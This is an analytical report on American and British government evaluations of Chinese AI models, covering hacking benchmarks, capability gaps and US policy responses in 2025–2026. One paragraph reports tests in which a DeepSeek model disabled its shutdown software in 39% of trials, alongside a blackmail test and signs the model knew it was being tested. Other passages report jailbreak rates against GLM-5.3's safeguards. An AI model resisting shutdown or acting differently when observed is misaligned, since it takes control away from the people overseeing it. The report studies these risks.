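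| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Executive quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, April 2025 | US and Chinese AI in general | About 3 |
| DeepSeek's benchmark results, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro and American models | About 2 |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | Its models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Outside estimates | Chinese and American models | About 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and public American models, five domains | About 8 |
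| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four domains | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | The same models, hacking only | About 4 |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |

CAISI based its July figures on comparing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with American models of similar ability. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

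The British and American results on hacking agree closely. The AI Security Institute also found that GLM-5.2 performed as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On the long attacks in its cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was only as good as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which accounts for the seven months at the upper end of the British estimate. Chinese models seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, which would also fit V4's poor result on PortBench.

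Suppose a health ministry needs six months to secure its hospitals after a closed American model shows a new hacking skill. If it relies on CAISI's overall gap of eight months, it will expect to finish two months early, but if the gap in hacking is only four months, criminals will have a free model with the same skill two months before the hospitals are ready. The ministry should therefore use the hacking figure.

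It is less certain that the gap is closing. The British institute's range for most of 2025, six to ten months, overlaps slightly with its latest one. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months to six between May and July, but in the meantime CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and added a new hacking benchmark. CAISI published scores for both Chinese models on eight tests. GLM-5.2 was within about two points of V4 on seven of them, and on the eighth, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 39% against V4's estimated 32%. Much of the apparent two-month gain may therefore come from the change of tests.

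Even a steady gap would be notable, because American companies can spend so much more. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary on a later Z.ai model, observed that American companies have a commanding lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

CAISI's May estimate also counts only models that the public could use. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but restricted access to it. In the July assessment, Mythos scored 57% on the new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Governments that want to measure the gap between the two countries' laboratories, rather than between their products, would have to include such models and would need the same information about unreleased Chinese models.

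### What CAISI added

Officials who had only DeepSeek's account would have thought that V4 was between two and six months behind. Within weeks, CAISI gave them a reason to doubt that. But outside estimates of about seven months were already close to CAISI's eight, and a difference of one month would change few decisions. CAISI's headline figure therefore added little for anyone who knew and trusted those estimates. It was more useful to officials who would act only on a number from their own government.

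The breakdown by skill was harder to get elsewhere. Nobody outside CAISI could run PortBench, and the center gave all the models the same software tools and computing budgets, which developers seldom do when they report their own scores. The results showed that V4 was close to the American models in science but far behind in hacking, which is more useful than an average to an official making a decision about a particular risk.

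CAISI also found that V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison again used a single American model, but this time CAISI explained why. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

Matching models by ability makes sense, because a cheap model that fails at the work is no substitute. But the filter may have favoured DeepSeek, because V4 does better on public benchmarks than on private ones, and an American model that equals it on private tests could be excluded. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, and left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

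V4's cost advantage also depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini. For input the system had already processed and stored, it charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI. An agent that keeps rereading the same files would therefore be relatively cheap to run on V4, while a program that reads each document once would gain less. V4 was usually cheaper than one American model of similar ability, but this evidence does not show that Chinese models are cheaper in general.

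### Tests that nobody can check

PortBench has the largest influence on the argument about V4's true ability in software, but outsiders cannot check whether its tasks are fair, whether its hidden checks contain mistakes, or whether its programming languages suit American models better. They also have to take CAISI's word that it fixed its suite of benchmarks in advance. CAISI says it did not choose the suite by results, but it did use results to choose which of its benchmarks to show in the chart contrasting DeepSeek's tests with its own, including only those on which V4 lagged.

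Secrecy also makes PortBench useful, because the next generation of models could train on the tasks if CAISI published them. CAISI could reduce the problem secrecy creates, though not solve it, by publishing a few retired tasks, letting an outside auditor inspect the rest, or depositing a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its scoring method. The July assessment included a longer appendix on the method, with margins of error for each test.

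Outsiders can already check much of the evaluation, because V4's parameters and most of the benchmarks are public. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the hacking challenges, where V4 scored 14 points lower than Opus 4.6. If they found no such gap, they would have reason to doubt the results on the private benchmarks as well.

Anyone repeating CAISI's tests would have to copy the conditions carefully, because small choices can change the scores. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in instructions, software tools and token budgets. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer that asked for answers in a set format, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. On a benchmark where the best models are only a few points apart, the wording of the prompt could change their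 ranking.

### After V4 Pro

By early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news showed no later evaluation of a DeepSeek model. CAISI had moved on to models from other Chinese developers. It assessed GLM-5.2 in July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) records that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2's successor on 17 September. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI.

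DeepSeek V4 appeared in the July assessment as a point of comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested, so the poor security it had found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 was not a fixed property of Chinese AI. CAISI ran the open-weight models without extra protective software, as someone who downloads them might, and the American models with all their developers' filters. This fairly compares what users get, but it does not show which country's developers train safer models.

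On 17 October DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017, which became the most-used model of the following week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. This time the independent test came from China. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University.

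Fangcun tested whether people could keep the model under control, which CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations had not reported on. The model was warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 39% of these tests it disabled the software meant to shut it down. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The group also found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one involving blackmail. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

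## US and British evaluations of Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. CAISI alone evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together. They published their results a week after the model came out and days before anyone could download it.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model on 6 November 2025. CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December and judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer when it was released. K2 Thinking still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4, both already several months old, on hacking and software tasks. It scored 40% on the Cybench hacking challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5 and 47% for Opus 4. It did better at mathematics and slightly beat GPT-5 on one of the two competition tests.

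CAISI called the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 overall, but the results were uneven. The two models scored the same on Cybench, while on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, the newer model scored 51% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 37%.

CAISI also asked K2 Thinking political questions in four languages. In Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, as many as the most censored model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An official who tried the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

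A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Low demand limits how far a model's censorship can spread, but it does little to reduce the risk of hacking, because a criminal needs only one copy.

### A result in seven days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability.

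CAISI's previous assessment had taken much longer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July but did not publish until 17 July, a day after K3 came out. The whole K3 assessment took less time than the nine days between the end of testing and publication.

The institutes saved time by running only a few tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to full control of the target. Another was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The table also includes the American average on ExploitBench, which was 76.2% according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

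| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | None reported | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 attempts |

K3's average of 17 steps includes the one run that reached the end. The other nine averaged about 15, so a typical attempt stalled less than halfway through. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The zero on ExploitBench is also uncertain, because a model that could take full control in 5% of such tasks would still score zero out of 41 about one time in eight.

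K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

### What the institutes left open

AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and said they could run only some tests because of how K3 was hosted. They also gave K3 a score on CAISI's usual scale of overall hacking ability. That score rests on ExploitBench alone, while every other model's score draws on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so K3's margin of error is wider. The margin also covers only chance variation within the 41 tasks. If K3 is unusually bad at attacking browsers, its overall score is too low, and the margin of error would not reflect that.

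AISI's usual caveat about The Last Ones, that it has no active defenders, also applies.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. This is the right comparison for judging which country's developers are ahead, but it overstates what a criminal could do with K3's American rivals, because the public versions of those models have safeguards that block much of this work.

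Shortly before the joint assessment, AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it intended to test K3 on its regular set of tasks once the weights were out. Such a test would have fixed the main weakness of the joint assessment. As of late November, AISI's blog listed no such test.

### Behind, but able to finish an attack

A reader could conclude from these results that China is behind, since K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench and got little more than halfway through the range on average. A reader could also conclude that a model anyone would soon be able to download can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network on its own, once someone has given it access.

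The institutes put the comparison with American models first. AISI's one-line summary is that K3 trails the leading American closed models. The key findings omit the fact that K3 completed the attack. The institutes report this only near the end of the document, where they also note that four closed models had already done the same.

Journalists differed on which finding to emphasize. Shen led with China's lag, while TechInformed led with the complete attack. The Decoder put the lag in its headline but also quoted the warning about weakly defended networks. No minister or White House official is known to have repeated either message about K3. Kanishka Narayan said in October that a country cannot isolate itself from widely available models, which is close to the warning, but no record ties the remark to this test.

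The gap also depends on whether one measures K3's average or its best attempt. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, a model from February, which puts K3 about five months behind. Measured by its best attempt, K3 is 100 days behind Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range.

For a defender, an attacker's best attempt matters more than the average one, because the attacker can try again. If K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, but K3 may cost more to run. On a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert someone.

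The assessment did not delay the release. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights arrived as promised, under a restrictive licence, which criminals can ignore. We found no record that either government took protective measures in those few days because of the finding. The people best placed to use it were probably those who defend networks, but four days is not enough time for them to secure a hospital's computers.

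### How quickly the finding aged

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 22 days after the K3 assessment. The company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). That is far above K3's 32% and close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, every gain came from later training, and hacking ability developed "faster than we expected". A developer can therefore make an evaluation obsolete without training a new base model, which is slow and expensive.

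Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. The delay seems to have achieved little. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, however, and chose the tests.

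Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the new model scored 81% on a hacking test where its predecessor had scored 33%. The test is probably ExploitBench, where K3's result was within a point of 33%, but no confirmation was found. Even if the tasks were the same, Moonshot may have given the model different tools or a larger token budget than the institutes did.

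| What the assessment of 23 July supported | What overtook it | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| K3 is better at hacking than the best earlier open-weight model, and so leads them | GLM-5.3's launch | 22 days |
| The best open-weight models cannot take full control of the target on ExploitBench | Anthropic's report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits | 68 days |
| Moonshot's best model scores less than half as much as the leading US models of July | K3.1 Pro's launch, if the test is the same | 93 days |
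| A downloadable model can finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network | Nothing | |

The institutes gave most prominence to comparisons between models, which go out of date at the next launch. Their warning about K3 itself will stay valid, because nobody can recall the copies and the people who hold them can only make them more capable.

Chinese models may still be behind, since American companies also released stronger models that autumn. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But the K3 assessment's estimate of the size of the gap is out of date, and a hospital needs that estimate to judge how long it has to prepare.

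Moonshot also announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which by The Next Web's account cut the score from 90.5% to 81%. This bears on the July finding about safeguards, because a user can easily strip out safeguards but has to retrain the model to restore missing knowledge. It is uncertain how long this protection lasts. Two days after the announcement, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight biological models worked, but that the effect did not necessarily survive further training.

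The joint assessment had publicly reported that K3's safeguards stopped nothing, which may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to curb its new model's hacking ability. But AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the curbs to a general fear of AI hacking, which had many other sources by October. No record connects the curbs to the institutes.

### Later official tests

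CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, 34 days after its launch, and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with its own evaluation on 30 October, which put the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That agrees with what Z.ai had said in August.

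By then the private evaluator Irregular had also tested the model. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

No official evaluation of K3.1 Pro was found by early December. If the Associated Press is right that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, CAISI may have tested the model without telling the public. Anyone relying on published official results would still be using the score for K3. No official evaluation devoted to a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was found either, although CAISI had included one when it tested K2 Thinking on political questions.

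### What two governments could add

Anyone with access to K3 could have run ExploitBench on it, and the model was available for a week before the institutes published. The American models' results were harder to reproduce, because a developer can switch off the safeguards on its own models but not on its rivals'. A fair comparison across American companies therefore needs an evaluator that all of them trust with unrestricted versions. But the institutes did not name the leading American models in their averages, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly.

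The Last Ones was also AISI's own test, and AISI had months of earlier results on it. One complete attack in ten attempts was more informative because the institutes could compare it with other models' results under the same limits.

AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access and exchange staff. That November and December they published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those tests depended on the developers' voluntary cooperation, whereas the two governments examined K3 without, as far as is known, a request from its developer.

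A joint test makes an American finding about a Chinese model easier for other countries to believe, especially after Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation as a contest with "adversary AI". But it gives up an independent check. The institutes' separate tests of GLM-5.2 had supported each other. For K3 they produced a single set of results, which officials should not count as two confirmations. With only a week, the institutes were probably still right to pool their work, provided that somebody ran separate tests later.

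## What Washington did with the findings on Chinese models

CAISI published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with AISI. Over roughly the same period, Congress and the Trump administration considered a series of restrictions on those models. Most remained drafts, threats or bills, and no public record shows that a CAISI result caused any of them.

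| Date | Measure or statement | What came of it | Reference to CAISI's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Barring federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models | A House committee recommended it, then its leaders introduced a bill | None, since CAISI had published no evaluation |
| 2025 | Blacklisting, a security advisory, conditions on hosting, supply-chain rules | Officials dropped all four | None found |
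| October 2025 | Lutnick's warning against relying on foreign AI | No restriction followed | Yes, the DeepSeek evaluation |
| April 2026 | White House memo and House bill on the copying of American models | The bill passed in committee | None found |
| July 2026 | Sanctions, blacklisting, a ban on cloud services | The administration backed off | None found |
| August 2026 | White House AI framework | It left open models alone | None found |
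| September 2026 | Bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | It advanced in Congress | None found |
| September 2026 | Security agencies' advisory on copying | Published | None found |
| November 2026 | Barring Chinese models from federal contract work | Two House committees recommended it | Yes, the GLM-5.3 evaluation |

### Proposals that came before the tests

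Members of Congress wanted restrictions before CAISI had published anything on a Chinese model. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended banning federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI, CyberScoop reported. In June the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would have required agencies to get approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use models from companies like DeepSeek, according to MeriTalk.

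Between those two steps, the same two politicians asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to focus the institute on China. Their letter of 23 May, described in House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), argued that the United States needed to better understand and predict China's progress. Two months later, President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the evaluations. The letter may not have caused the order, but the sequence suggests that in 2025 policy influenced the testing more than the reverse. On 1 August, senators also wrote to Lutnick about DeepSeek's security. Their letter, on the website of the U.S. Senate (2025), relied on news reports that DeepSeek was helping China's military.

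The administration's plans are harder to judge. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for American access to them. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging companies from using the models. The White House considered letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four measures.

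Axios does not mention CAISI in that account, and the first published evaluation came at the end of September. But Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that he saw the center test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The officials who drafted the supply-chain rules that summer may therefore have seen test results that the public had not. No record shows that they used the results, and if they did, the results were not enough to save the rules.

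### Lutnick's use of the results

Lutnick's opinion of Chinese AI was public well before the evaluation. In March 2025, according to Benzinga's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Sounds Alarm On AI Threats*, he called for tighter controls on open-source models and wanted American industry to lead security audits of companies like DeepSeek.

When CAISI published its DeepSeek results that autumn, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used them to support the same view. He wrote on X that DeepSeek "lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering", and said that these weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025).

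Lutnick cited the research almost entirely to back a position already held, and he chose the wrong results for his argument. Poor programming skill makes a model a bad purchase, and poor hacking skill makes it less useful to criminals, but neither makes it dangerous to rely on. CAISI's findings on hijacked agents and censorship would have supported him better.

Lutnick announced no restriction along with the results. No public statement by him about CAISI's results on the Kimi models was found, although he took part in the administration's debate after Kimi K3 came out.

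### July 2026: the ban that did not happen

Washington reacted to Kimi K3 before any official test of it appeared. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called its performance "concerning" on 17 July, the day after the model's launch. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he pointed to its first place on Frontend Code Arena, an AI evaluation platform. By 20 July, Axios was reporting that the push for a ban had revived. Some officials who had blocked the earlier measures had left, and Chinese models had improved.

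That week Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a larger one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies used the method for large-scale theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) covered both the threat and the joint CAISI and AISI assessment of 23 July, but did not link them.

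There was little reason to link the accusation to the assessment. The assessment measured how well K3 could hack, which does not show where its abilities came from, since copied and original models can each be weak or strong. The accusation was also older than K3. Kratsios had made a similar one in an April memo (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill against the practice at about the same time (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*).

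Behind the public threats, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating the options with Bessent and Lutnick. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report, lists the options as sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. They also discussed which models federal agencies could use. The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

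The joint assessment came out in the middle of the debate and could have helped to calm it. Its main finding was that K3 trailed the leading American models. Sacks, who had called the model's performance concerning, soon wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to AFP's *US v China*.

But the New York Times attributed the retreat to an outcry from Silicon Valley. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would use national security to shut out cheaper competitors. They argued that open models speed up innovation and help cyber defence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the Chinese models as "excellent", which suggests he was not relying on a test that showed them lagging. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was also due to visit in September, and people in the industry expected no harsh measures before then. Pressure from companies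 is therefore a much better-documented reason for the retreat than reassurance from the institutes. A memo or message using the K3 results to argue against a ban would change that judgement, but none has come to light.

### Measures since July

In early August the White House completed a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

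The House was also considering the shortage of American alternatives to Chinese models. By early September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such a law could give CAISI's evaluations a regular official use.

That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also issued a joint advisory on distillation. (CISA defends critical infrastructure.) The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through proxies and shared accounts, and recommended defences. Such evidence comes from investigating accounts and network traffic, so CAISI's capability tests could not have supplied it.

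By early December no record was found that the government had carried out Bessent's threat against Moonshot.

### The House report of November 2026

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, opened a joint investigation of Chinese models in April 2026. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), linked the inquiry to growing concern about copying. By 31 July they were also examining what happens when American companies build the models into products that handle sensitive data, according to *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The two committees published their findings on 20 November.

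Most of the evidence came from outside CAISI. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, supplied documents and briefings. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months. The committees also found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek.

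| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese models | Company records and briefings |
| Chinese developers copied American models | Federal investigations |
| China's military wants these models | Chinese procurement records |
| Criminals already use them | Public reports of attacks on South Korean banks |
| Their hacking ability is rising quickly | Anthropic's tests and CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.3 |

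The House Committee on Homeland Security published the findings with a foreword by the chairmen, who drew on CAISI's work in their argument about hacking. They wrote that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had identified the latest model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3) as the best open-weight model yet at hacking. They also cited an unnamed American developer's finding that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. This second finding matches Anthropic's September report.

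Anthropic stands to gain if Washington restricts cheaper rivals, so the warning could be dismissed as marketing. CAISI's test was useful because it came from the government and made that harder. But CAISI's finding, as the chairmen cited it, compares the model only with other open-weight models. Anthropic was still the only source for the more alarming comparison, with an American model that its maker considered too dangerous for general release.

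The chairmen concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI had already given them grounds for this in July, when it put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking, though readers had to look past the overall score to see it. The GLM-5.3 result strengthened the evidence.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to fund an American open-weight programme. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. In April 2025, Moolenaar's committee had already proposed keeping federal agencies away from Chinese AI, so CAISI cannot have inspired that proposal. CAISI's evaluation of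 GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, may have made the argument more urgent. Drafts from before that date would show whether the chairmen strengthened their wording afterwards.

### What ordinary evaluations may miss

The recommendation most relevant to CAISI is that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically, which would turn CAISI's occasional reports into regular work. The committees warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", so CAISI would also need new kinds of test.

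Remler describes an experiment in which the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of its programs normally contained such a flaw, the figure could rise to 30% with a sensitive topic in the prompt. An ordinary programming test would not show this, because its tasks do not mention Tibet or Tiananmen Square. A tester would have to give the model the same task with and without the topic and compare the results.

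Testing also helps buyers only if they know which model a product contains. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, a customer who had read every CAISI evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi would have had no reason to apply those findings to Composer 2. The proposed bill of materials would address this gap.

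### Which decisions a test could change

Many of the measures Washington considered do not depend on how a model performs. Remler gives two precedents for restricting foreign technology under the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. In June 2024 the department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because the company was subject to Russian law, regardless of how well the product worked. In January 2025 it instead prohibited a category of connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian control.

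A CAISI score would have almost no value under a Kaspersky-style ban, because officials would make the same decision whatever the score. The same is true of sanctions for copying, which depend on what a company did. A rule for a category of AI models would need technical limits, for example on how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, and test results could help officials set them. The results could also help officials decide which uses to restrict, since a model that is unsafe for handling email might be harmless for sorting restaurant reviews offline.

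Remler sees voluntary standards as another route. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and later became a condition of defence contracts. A standard for AI models could follow the same path, which would give CAISI's tests practical force without making CAISI a regulator.

### The charge of politicised evaluation

Chinese commentators have accused the United States of presenting competition as a security concern. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, introduces a translation of Remler's report on Chinese AI, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The introduction calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and says it uses various "security threats" to lobby the government to suppress China. It also argues that cheap Chinese models threaten Washington's ability to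 use widely adopted American technology as a weapon, as it did when it restricted Russia's access to software.

This criticism targets a think tank's report, but it also applies to CAISI, because Lutnick presented CAISI's first evaluation as a contest with an adversary. Some Western observers have made similar points about American policy. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the July dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to blacklist Chinese companies to protect investment in American ones.

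A political motive for ordering a test does not make the result wrong. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat many of CAISI's measurements. The censorship is also unlikely to be an American invention, because Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values". The criticism applies more to the choice of what to test and to what officials say about the results. According to Remler, AISI's published model evaluations had the opposite bias before 2026, because they covered only American systems.

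CAISI has also stopped publishing some findings that would embarrass China. Ro Khanna, now the senior Democrat on the House select committee, complained to Lutnick in August that the center no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026) links the change to reports about the center's lack of a permanent leader. In the letter, Khanna (2026) also cited the joint assessment's finding on K3's safeguards. If CAISI existed only to attack Chinese AI, it would have had good reason to keep publishing the censorship results. But the omission is compatible with another kind of political control, in which officials decide what the public may see.

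### A report within 72 hours

In June 2026, before Kimi K3 was released, Remler (2026) proposed in *Red Lines* that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Secret parts would go to the rest of the government, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours. The rule would cover new model families and important upgrades from at least seven developers. Each assessment would at least test for agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Remler wanted Congress to give CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for this, at least as much as its appropriation for 2026.

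CAISI has never published an assessment that quickly. Its own assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out 31 to 36 days after launch, and the joint assessment of K3 came out after seven days. Remler later cited the joint assessment as proof that governments can publish within days if they get clear direction.

The best argument for fast reports is that businesses adopt models quickly. A company that learns of a flaw in the first week can choose another model before it builds a product and risks DoorDash's six months of replacement work. Officials also form opinions early. A 72-hour report on K3 would have appeared on 19 July, a day before the news that the push for a ban had revived, but two days after Sacks had formed his opinion from a leaderboard.

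A faster report would rest on less testing. Even with seven days, CAISI and AISI had to base K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark. Hijacking and jailbreak tests are probably easier to automate and would suit a short deadline, but long simulated attacks would not. If three days of testing turned up nothing alarming, the report could give false reassurance. CAISI could reduce that risk by first publishing a short list of confirmed weaknesses, then waiting for fuller tests before it says how capable the model is. Early reports would also stay useful for longer if CAISI followed Remler's advice to focus more on what a model can do and less on how far it trails American ones.

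A deadline would help most where the delay comes after testing. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 nine days before it published, and the DeepSeek-R1 results went unpublished for months. Publishing these results sooner would not have lowered their quality.

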